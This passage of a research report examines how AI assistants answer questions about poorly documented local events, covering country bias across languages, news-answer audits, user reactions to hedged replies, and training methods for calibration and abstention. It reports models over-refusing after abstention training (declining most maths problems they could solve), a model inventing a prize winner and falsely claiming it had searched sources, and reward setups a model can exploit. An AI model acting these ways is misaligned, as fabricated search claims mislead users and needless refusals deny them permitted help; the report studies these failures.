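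These models are now old, and trivia questions about dances and birthplaces differ from questions about last week's council vote. Further training on local newspapers would help a model know that a town holds a festival every September, but it wouldn't help with a cancellation reported after the training cutoff.

### Answers for the wrong country

Someone who asks whether teachers are on strike tomorrow may not name a town or even a country, so the assistant has to guess. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 such questions in 12 languages. The questions were about laws, dates, measurements and other facts that vary between countries, and only the language hinted at which country the user meant.

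In the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50% of replies contained the answer for the United States. Coincidence would account for only 26%; Indonesia and the United States, for example, have the same legal drinking age. Most of the excess came from replies that still took some account of the user's part of the world. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose an answer that was right for the United States and for only some of the countries that share the language. In 6.5%, it replaced the local answer altogether. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American one.

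Models also favoured large countries over small ones that share their language. Replies in French over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. Someone in Bamako who asks in French about tomorrow's teachers' strike could therefore get an answer about France. If the assistant finds no strike in France, it may deny a real one in Mali.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant made the American bias stronger and the bias towards large countries weaker, probably because assistants list more alternatives, and the United States is usually among them. Earlier question-answering systems were biased too. *SituatedQA* (2021) found that they tended to assume the user was in the United States or India.

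Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity but doesn't prevent every error. Among models that got more than 70% of such questions right, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes. Overall accuracy can hide this pattern, so *MAPLE* (2026) pairs countries that have different answers to the same question and checks whether the model changes its reply.

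*Location Not Found* tested widely spoken languages and fairly stable facts, so its percentages don't show how often an assistant would look for a village event in the wrong country. An assistant can reduce the risk by saying which place it has assumed: "I found no reports of a teachers' strike in Mali tomorrow. Did you mean another country?"

### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much broader comparison, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters asked the same 30 or so questions in late May and early June 2025, translating them where necessary. The assistants could use the web, and each question included a request to use the broadcaster's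 own reports where possible.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra questions that individual broadcasters had added.

In the EBU's study, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% for one broadcaster to 67% for another. Each broadcaster assessed only about 120 answers, so each share has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range, but some journalists may have been stricter than others, and the broadcasters' websites differed in how easily assistants could use them. The EBU warns that it didn't design the study to compare languages or countries.

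The EBU (2025) found serious errors for every language and assistant it studied, and its press release described the problem as "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". But Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants, and the study leaves open whether some languages also had many more errors than others.

Assistants were more likely to link to their sources when they answered in English, a difference that didn't depend on the journalists' judgement. Users who ask in another language may have more trouble checking the reply. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though it had asked for its own Georgian site.

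The answers sometimes varied with the audience too. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT named Canada and Mexico as the main targets. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, and Perplexity named the European Union. The broadcasters used different assistants and requested different sources, so the comparison can't show what effect the language itself had.

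The study is mostly evidence about language, not about sparse online records, because its main questions concerned world news, such as whether Türkiye is in the European Union. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call for new AI rules in July 2026, still relied on the 2025 results. It also reported that 10% of people in a large international survey now used chatbots for news.

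### Which language to search in

Traditional search engines depend heavily on matching words, so an English search can miss a Romanian report if the two share only the name of the village. Newer search methods convert both the query and the page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so they can match "road closed" to a notice in another language.

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) measured the effect of language by translating the documents needed to answer difficult English questions into other languages. A standard word-matching search method then found far fewer of them. A meaning-based method did best throughout, but much of the evidence still didn't reach the models. Giving the models all the evidence directly raised their accuracy by more than 55 percentage points with the original documents and by roughly 65–75 points with the translated ones. Every model still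 did worse with the translated documents, so the models also had more difficulty reading them.

A model may search in English even when the user writes in another language. *MARCA* (2026) compared web research in English and Portuguese and found that some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored more than 5% lower in Portuguese. One suggested explanation is that they translate the user's question into English before searching, which doesn't work when only Brazilian pages contain the answer. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web by hand for answers to local questions that the best models had got wrong. Six of the answers were harder to find in English, where searches often led to nothing or to a wrong answer.

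Recent models switch languages, but often not well enough. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models 200 puzzles that required evidence in at least two languages. To identify the town of Čelinac, for example, a model had to find a church whose only usable name was in French and a person whose only usable name was in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%.

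Only 5.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify came from staying in the original language or falling back on English. In 37.8%, the model tried some but not all of the necessary languages, and in 22.2% it switched to a language that didn't help. Most of the other errors came after the model had tried every necessary language, usually because it failed to find or connect all the evidence.

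Zeng and colleagues also asked each question in a language associated with one of its clues. Average accuracy rose slightly. The model tried too few languages in 13.5% of errors, compared with about 51% for questions in English or Chinese, but it went to the wrong language in 34.3%, compared with about 15%.

The puzzles hid the names of people and places, and the models had up to six hours to solve each one. A question about a festival usually names the village, which makes the right language easier to guess. But an assistant that has to reply within seconds may run only one search, so it could search only in English much more often than these models did.

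The language of a user's question can affect how well the assistant uses a page it has found. In *MLAIRE* (2026), models answered non-English questions substantially less accurately from an English passage than from one with the same meaning in the question's language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that citations were also more accurate when the source and the question were in the same language. A German visitor who asks about Jurilovca may therefore get a worse answer than a Romanian would, even if the assistant finds the same notice for both.

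The user's language matters most when sources disagree. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave models documents on the same subject in two languages. The language of the question made little difference when one document merely lacked the relevant fact, but much more when the documents contradicted each other. If a German travel page advertised the festival and a Romanian notice said it was cancelled, visitors asking in German and Romanian could get opposite answers from the same evidence. An assistant can avoid this by giving both statements with their dates and saying that the notice came from the organiser.

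The search language also affects how much an empty search should count. Suppose a festival is 70% likely to have taken place and, if it did, 80% likely to have been reported. If a report exists, an English search would find it 20% of the time and a Romanian search 90% of the time. Finding nothing in English lowers the estimate that the festival took place only to 66%, while finding nothing in Romanian lowers it to 40%. An assistant that says "I found no report" should therefore say which languages it searched in.

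## How people act on an answer that expresses doubt

Telling users which languages the assistant searched in helps only if they use that information sensibly. Each of the three views also depends on how users respond. Abstaining works only if they take "I cannot confirm this" as leaving the question open. Expressing graded doubt works only if they adjust their beliefs to match it, and leaving the verdict to them works only if they weigh or check sources. The closest experiments used news headlines, rumours, medical questions and trivia rather than village events.

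### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to see the headlines alone, with a fact-check by ChatGPT, or with a button that revealed the fact-check. In 2024, at reviewers' request, they added groups who saw fact-checks written by people.

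ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, produced the fact-checks in early 2023. That model is now very old, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of today's assistants, but the experiment is still useful evidence of how people react to a wrong or unsure fact-check. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave unsure answers for the other two. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave unsure answers for the other 13.

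Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, people who always saw ChatGPT's had about 13 percentage points lower belief in the four true headlines it called false, and 9 points higher belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks made no significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this by 18 points, but they always gave a clear and correct verdict, which may matter more than who wrote them.

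The effect of ChatGPT's doubt matters most for local events, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from two headlines and an exploratory analysis, and the true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 16 points. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief in the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was also unsure about.

The rise may have come from the wording of ChatGPT's unsure replies, which often said that the claim was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. Some readers may have remembered only "possible". ChatGPT's other verdicts may also have mattered. It called 22 of the 40 headlines false, and 13 of the 15 it was unsure about were true, so anyone who took its doubt as a hint that a headline was true would usually have been right. Both explanations would also predict more belief in the 13 true headlines, which counts against them. Still,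 people could well judge "I cannot confirm that" by an assistant's usual answers, and may hear it as a mild endorsement from an assistant that readily denies claims.

When people could choose whether to see the fact-check, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-check may not have caused this, because people chose whether to look. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds. The visitors who asked ChatGPT about Jurilovca after seeing the festival advertised may also have made up their minds before asking.

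### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. All participants could consult other sources.

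| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrase made a statistically significant difference compared with answers that expressed no doubt. The differences in agreement and accuracy between the first-person and impersonal groups could also be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that the first-person phrase works better than the impersonal one.

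Kalai and colleagues argued for sometimes withholding doubtful answers, assuming that some people disregard warnings, and many did here. When the AI gave a wrong answer and said it wasn't sure, about 48% of people still gave that answer. Without AI, 35% got the same questions wrong.

In the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people seemed much more cautious. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only 25 responses. It may also be easier to reject a doubtful answer than to find a better one, which the people answering medical questions had to do.

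The third view depends on people reading the sources. Kim and colleagues found that people clicked a link for about a third of the AI's answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. An assistant that attributes a festival date to a travel agency should therefore say in the reply itself that the agency isn't the organiser.

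### What readers can tell from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers could tell when a model was likely to be right. In the study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was correct. With the models' usual explanations, readers distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than guessing (AUROC about 0.6). The models' internal confidence did so more accurately (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78), so the models contained information about their likely errors that their wording didn't convey. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar AUROC range for models, 0.70 to 0.85, across studies of realistic factual questions.

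Steyvers and colleagues found that adding "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to a model's answer moved readers' estimates of how likely it was to be right in the expected direction. When the phrase matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers didn't answer more of the questions correctly themselves, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Someone who doubts an answer about a local festival can call the town hall to check.

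Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence helps readers only if that confidence indicates how likely the answer is to be right. On Kale's local questions in Marathi, the confidence that models stated before answering barely indicated this, so wording matched to it would give readers little help.

Longer explanations also made readers more confident in an answer without making them better at spotting errors. Background information may do the same for claims about events. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) includes a conversation with someone who thought a genuine report about elections in Kyrgyzstan was probably fake, but became completely certain it was real after an AI explained the country's politics and election procedures. But a description of past festivals in Jurilovca could make someone just as certain about one that wasn't taking place.

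### Percentages, labels and reasons

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several ways of showing doubt. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots showed confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label reading high or low confidence, or the same label in a chat bubble. Others had source icons, alone or with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. The rest had no indicator.

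On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those marked low-confidence at 3.62. This small gap didn't depend significantly on whether the answer came with a number, a label or a sentence. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, although most of the eight people the researchers interviewed beforehand preferred them as more exact. The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked.

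Hedging can push some people away from the position an answer supports. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response and rated them again. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position when it hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral and 13.2 when it was emphatic. They moved away from its position in 22.7% of cases when it hedged, compared with 17.6% when it was neutral. (The text gives 45.1% for emphatic responses, but the paper's counts imply about 17.5%.) If an assistant says "I'm not sure, but I think the festival is off", a few people may therefore become more confident that it is on. Some may misread the reply, since people in the study misidentified the AI's position in about one case in ten.

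More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking doubt on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on each relationship an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. The paper warns that people may rely on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking for themselves.

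### Four wordings of one reply

Suppose someone asks whether a school held its fair last Saturday. The assistant finds no report of the fair and estimates a 65% chance that it took place. The experiments give some idea of how readers would interpret four possible wordings of the answer, although none of them tested this kind of question.

| Reply | Likely effect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
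| There is no evidence that the fair took place. | Readers lean towards thinking that it didn't. | The evidence concerns a fact-checker's tag, not an assistant's reply. |
| I cannot confirm this. | Some readers trust the assistant less or check elsewhere. | Belief in the fair could move either way. |
| I found no report, and events like this often go unreported. | Readers feel better informed, but may check less. | Readers may still take the missing report as a denial. |
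| There is a 65% chance that the fair took place. | Readers interpret the number differently, and it may change little. | The experiment tested confidence in an answer, not the chance of an event. |

The evidence is strongest for the first reply. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021), 11,145 young American adults rated rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes had listed as unproven. They gave ratings from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true) before and after seeing a randomly chosen fact-check result. Final ratings were 0.21 points lower with "Lack of Evidence" than with no result, and close to those with "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no significant difference.

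Readers would therefore probably take "There is no evidence" as a mild denial. That would suit the claim about last week's explosion, but not the one about the school fair, which the assistant thinks probably took place. Readers who wrongly concluded that there was no fair might also be hard to correct. Park and colleagues found that people who initially disbelieved a rumour changed their views less on seeing "Mostly True" than believers did on seeing "Mostly False".

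"I cannot confirm this" is harder to assess, because the phrases that Kim and Steyvers tested all came with an answer. In the medical experiment, 21% of people who saw first-person doubt blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. That would suit supporters of the abstaining view, who want readers to take the reply as a statement about the assistant and not about the fair. But first-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, and a few participants thought the AI was hedging to avoid responsibility.

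It also prompted more people to search for themselves, which can backfire. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* summarises an experiment in which 3,006 people rated recent news stories. Those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, perhaps because the search results included more false stories. An assistant that can't confirm the fair should suggest calling the school office instead of searching the web.

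The third reply is most comparable to the sentence about sources that Warren and colleagues tested. People rated that sentence highest for giving them enough information to judge an answer, although it did significantly better only than the chat bubble. Its low-confidence form gave a reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, whereas "Events like this often go unreported" gives a reason not to read much into a missing report. It seems plausible, though untested, that this would stop readers from treating the missing report as a denial. Park and colleagues attribute the effect of "Lack of Evidence" to people's aversion to missing information, and the third reply explains why the information is missing.

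The third reply is the best of the four for the school fair, mainly because the first is likely to mislead. The assistant could add a percentage if someone asks for one, as long as it makes clear that this is a rough estimate of the chance that the fair took place.

### Readers who already know the answer

A parent who ran the cake stall at a fair knows that the fair took place. Wu and colleagues found that people with strong initial beliefs changed them less after reading the AI's response, so a hedged reply probably wouldn't make her doubt her memory, though it could change her opinion of the assistant.

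In the chatbot experiment, once people learned whether the answer was right, the way the screenshot showed confidence or sources no longer significantly affected their trust. Among those who had seen a high or low confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell further when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. The parent already knows the right answer when she reads the reply, so a confident denial would probably damage her trust more than a hedged one.

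None of these experiments shows how someone who attended the fair would react to a reply that doesn't say whether their claim is true. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better than others at judging the models' answers about it, so a long-time resident who missed the fair might be no better than a visitor at spotting a wrong reply.

Records of real conversations can fill only part of this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that these records show what users say next, but mostly not what users believe or later decide. If the parent closes the chat without replying, the developer can't tell whether she accepted the assistant's doubt or decided not to ask the assistant about the village again.

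## Whether training can produce suitable uncertainty

An assistant's doubt helps only if it falls on the right claims, however it is worded. Developers can try to teach a model which claims to doubt after its first stage of training, by showing it suitable replies or by scoring its own. Both methods reduce false answers to general-knowledge questions, but they work less well on obscure subjects, including most village events.

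### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers, can teach a model to guess. If a model has no information about a minor politician's birthplace, training it to reply with the right town mostly teaches it to name a town whether or not it has that information.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by having the model answer each training question once, then sorting the questions by whether its answer matched the reference answer. They added "I am sure" after the correct answer to each question the model had got right and "I am unsure" after the correct answer to each one it had got wrong, then trained the model on the result. In a variant, they replaced the answer to each question it had got wrong with a phrase such as "It is not known".

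Researchers trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights on 5,575 questions about facts such as people's citizenship. On similar new questions, a variant that could decline to answer gave 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones per hundred, and declined the other 56. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning gave 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones. The variant therefore prevented about 28 errors per hundred questions but lost about as many right answers, which is a good exchange for claims about arrests but not for claims about festivals.

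Models trained with "I am sure" and "I am unsure" refused 96–99% of questions about invented things, such as how long a creature called the Leogoteo lives. But as with PhantomBench, a model that refused every unfamiliar name would have scored just as well.

Refusal can also spread to questions the model could have answered. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with the same kind of sorting. A model trained with that sorting on factual questions declined 91% of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them.

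Zhang and colleagues also sorted questions without using reference answers. They asked the model each question ten times and treated the half whose answers disagreed most as uncertain. A developer could do this for local events that nobody has checked. But it would miss consistent mistakes, such as wrongly giving September as the month of the Jurilovca festival in all ten answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

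In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, receives a numerical reward for its reply, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence makes no difference to the score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and changed the reward to

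c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is 0 when q equals p, and any other q lowers the reward. If a model's answer about a festival is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36. Stating either 90% or 30% gives 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. A model that states q = p gets an average reward of p², which grows with p, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

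Without the first c in the formula, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero, and it became the perfectly calibrated but always wrong model that Kalai and colleagues described.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 20,000 questions that each required two paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, always mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. This resembles a web search that sometimes misses the relevant page. The table compares the resulting model with the same model trained on the ordinary reward.

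| Questions | Right answers, confidence reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, confidence reward | AUROC, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The new reward reduced accuracy little or not at all, and the model still answered every question. Its calibration carried over well to trivia but poorly to obscure facts. It got only 12% of the obscure questions right, so nearly all of the 34-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy must have been overconfidence. It got 91% of the common-sense questions right, so most of the gap there must have been underconfidence. The model may have kept the middling confidence that suited its training questions.

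One reply shows what this could mean for a local event. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model invented a name and gave it 25% confidence. It explained that the awarding society's website and other reliable sources had no information on the winner, and that perhaps nobody had received the prize that year. There was a winner, and the model had not searched any website. Its 25% is much better than the 100% that the ordinarily trained model gave to a different invented name. But a similar reply about a harvest supper would still include a made-up detail and a false claim that a search had found nothing.

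It is unclear whether calibration can carry over from one subject to a very different one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using rewards from the same family as the Brier score. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This doesn't show that any of the three was well calibrated. A model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.54 on SimpleQA.

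### Ranking silence above an error

The confidence reward suits the graded view because the model always gives an answer with a confidence level. For the abstaining view, developers can score abstentions directly, as Wei and colleagues did by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Their training procedure samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. Suppose a model replies four times to a question about a festival, twice with a wrong answer and twice with "I don't know". The average is −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and training encourages them. If abstentions also scored −1, all four replies would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. If one reply is right and three are abstentions,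 the average is 0.25. The abstentions are then below average, so training discourages abstaining on a question the model can sometimes answer.

Researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from the same set.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
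| No documents, after training | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents, after training | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, training reduced errors by about 28 per hundred questions and right answers by between one and two. This was a far better trade-off than in the earlier LLaMA experiment, although the models and questions differed. With documents, the model also gave more right answers.

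The losses were larger where the model had been least accurate. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that require several facts, training reduced a Qwen model's correct answers without documents from 7.9% to 3.6%, a loss of more than half, and its wrong answers from 76.7% to 5.3%. An assistant trained this way would invent far fewer local events, but it might also stop giving much of the little local information it had.

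A developer can adjust the balance between abstentions and errors by changing the reward. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining, Llama abstained on 33.7% of the questions with documents and made errors on 15.8%. When they deducted half a point for abstaining, it abstained on 15.4% and made errors on 26.9%.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that leading models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the instructions warned of severe penalties for errors. They then trained models with an adjustable error penalty. When a trained model abstains, their system can pass the question to another model or ask the same one again. An assistant could also treat its own abstention as a reason to search the web.

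### Training the model or checking its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate checker that selects which of its answers to show. In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They scored replies with a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty.

To build the checker, the researchers had the original model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a copy of the model on these 8,000 answers to predict whether an answer was right. They adjusted the checker's predictions using 500 other questions and showed an answer only if the checker's estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. They compared this with a filter that used the original model's judgement of its own answers, adjusted in the same way.

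On new trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the checker showed answers to 30.9% of questions and the filter to 20.2%. Of the answers shown, 14.5% were wrong with the checker and 23.0% with the filter. Per hundred questions, the checker showed about 26 right answers and the filter about 16, and each showed four or five wrong ones.

Twelve reinforcement-learning runs by Terven and colleagues gave no such clear result. They varied how many replies they compared at a time, how many thresholds the model practised on, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold, but none of these changes helped consistently. Comparing replies may be part of the problem. If every reply in a group gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence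 against the better results Wei and colleagues got with a different set-up.

The checker did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The grading software accepted only listed answers, so it marked some correct answers wrong. A person who reviewed 150 replies from both question sets found 40 such mistakes. Correcting them brought the score on NQ-Open close to that of always abstaining, but not clearly above it.

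### Whether models follow a stated threshold

If models reliably followed a stated confidence threshold, a developer could require more confidence for claims about an arrest than for claims about a festival. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

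The threshold had almost nothing to do with this apparent caution. With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models abstained 5.5 points less often at the stricter threshold. On average, a model declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. Telling the models the probability that their answer was right barely helped. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following the rule exactly.

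The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, so Moon's finding may not apply to them. That finding still shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is adjusting to the stakes.

Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold that it was not trained on. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." After training at four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still made it answer when it would otherwise have abstained. An assistant trained like this might confirm an arrest because someone had asked for a brief reply.

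The model's choice of which questions to answer was also no better than a choice based on how often other models got each question right. Moon concludes that the model had learned a "difficulty prior", a sense of which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. But in a single run with a Qwen model, training on the model's own record worked better than training on another model's, so the problem isn't universal.

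### Training a model without names

Another approach is to keep the model from memorizing facts, so that it has to rely on search results. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and events in the training text with numbered placeholders. A person's placeholder stayed the same within a document but changed in the next, so the model could learn how language works without learning facts about that person. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved text in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

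Researchers trained small models, with up to 3 billion weights, on text without names and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on the same text with names intact. At 1.7 billion weights, the model trained without names answered 2.1% of one set of factual questions correctly without documents, compared with 27.3% for the model trained with names. When both had to use retrieved Wikipedia passages to answer questions from Google users, the model trained without names was right more often (44.9% against 35.7%) and abstained more often (19% against 11%). When the models could choose whether to search, the model trained without names searched for 56% of questions, against 41% for the other, and had a lower rate of unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%).

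This is attractive for the Jurilovca festival because the model would have no memory of past Septembers to extrapolate from. But it would depend entirely on the pages it found, including the travel agencies' offers. A placeholder would also hide that Jurilovca is a Romanian name, which is a strong hint to search in Romanian. The software missed 10–13% of names, and the missed names were more likely to be rare, so village names may be among the hardest to hide.

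General knowledge might survive. A model could still learn that parish suppers seldom make the news and fatal explosions usually do, because neither pattern depends on a name. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and results from models this small can't establish whether the method would suit a leading assistant.

### What a model would learn about undocumented events

All the reward schemes need someone to know the right answer, so developers train on questions with documented answers. Every such question has a known answer, so "I don't know" is the best reply only when the model can't recall the answer or find it in the text. The model may therefore learn to refuse questions about obscure subjects, whatever the evidence. The mathematics problems that a model declined and the difficulty prior in OLMo 3 both suggest this. So does PhantomBench, in which models that abstained more on invented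 names also abstained more on rare real ones.

A developer who adds invented events to the training questions risks teaching the model that obscure events didn't happen. Suppose the training set has 1,000 local event claims for which a search finds nothing, and 900 of the events are invented because those are easy to produce. If the model can't tell the real events from the invented ones, it maximizes the confidence reward by answering "no" to every claim with 90% confidence. The three-way reward also favours "no", which earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If half of the unreported events that real users ask about did take place, the model will be wrong about half of them while still reporting 90% confidence. The Brier score rewards confidence that matches the frequencies in the training set, which helps users only to the extent that the training set resembles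 their questions.

Changing the proportion of invented events would shift the error without removing it. To learn that a missing report is stronger evidence against an explosion than against a supper, a model needs examples of real events that left no report, alongside invented ones of the same kinds. The true answers would have to come from sources outside the web, such as parish diaries, hall bookings and fire service logs. An experiment could train a model on these cases, with empty search results, and then ask it about towns it had not seen. If the training worked, the model would lower its estimate a lot for the explosion and only a little for the supper. None of these papers reports such an experiment. The closest is the work with missing Wikipedia paragraphs, where the model learned to be less sure when the evidence was absent, but the absence of a paragraph was never itself evidence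 about the answer.

Collecting thousands of such cases would be expensive, but a filter on a model's answers may need far fewer. In one of Moon's tests, a filter adjusted on 100 labelled questions scored worse than always abstaining, while one adjusted on 200 scored better, and using all 2,540 added little. A few hundred checked claims from one region might be enough to start, but they might not work for another region. A filter that Moon adjusted on general trivia scored worse than always abstaining when applied, at a threshold of 0.75, to a set that included many obscure subjects.

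None of these rewards was designed for the third view, on which the assistant reports who says what. If an assistant replied that three agencies advertised different dates and that it had found no announcement from the town hall, a three-way grader would probably score the reply 0 as an abstention, the same as a bare "I don't know". To teach that kind of answer, developers would have to reward accurate attribution separately.

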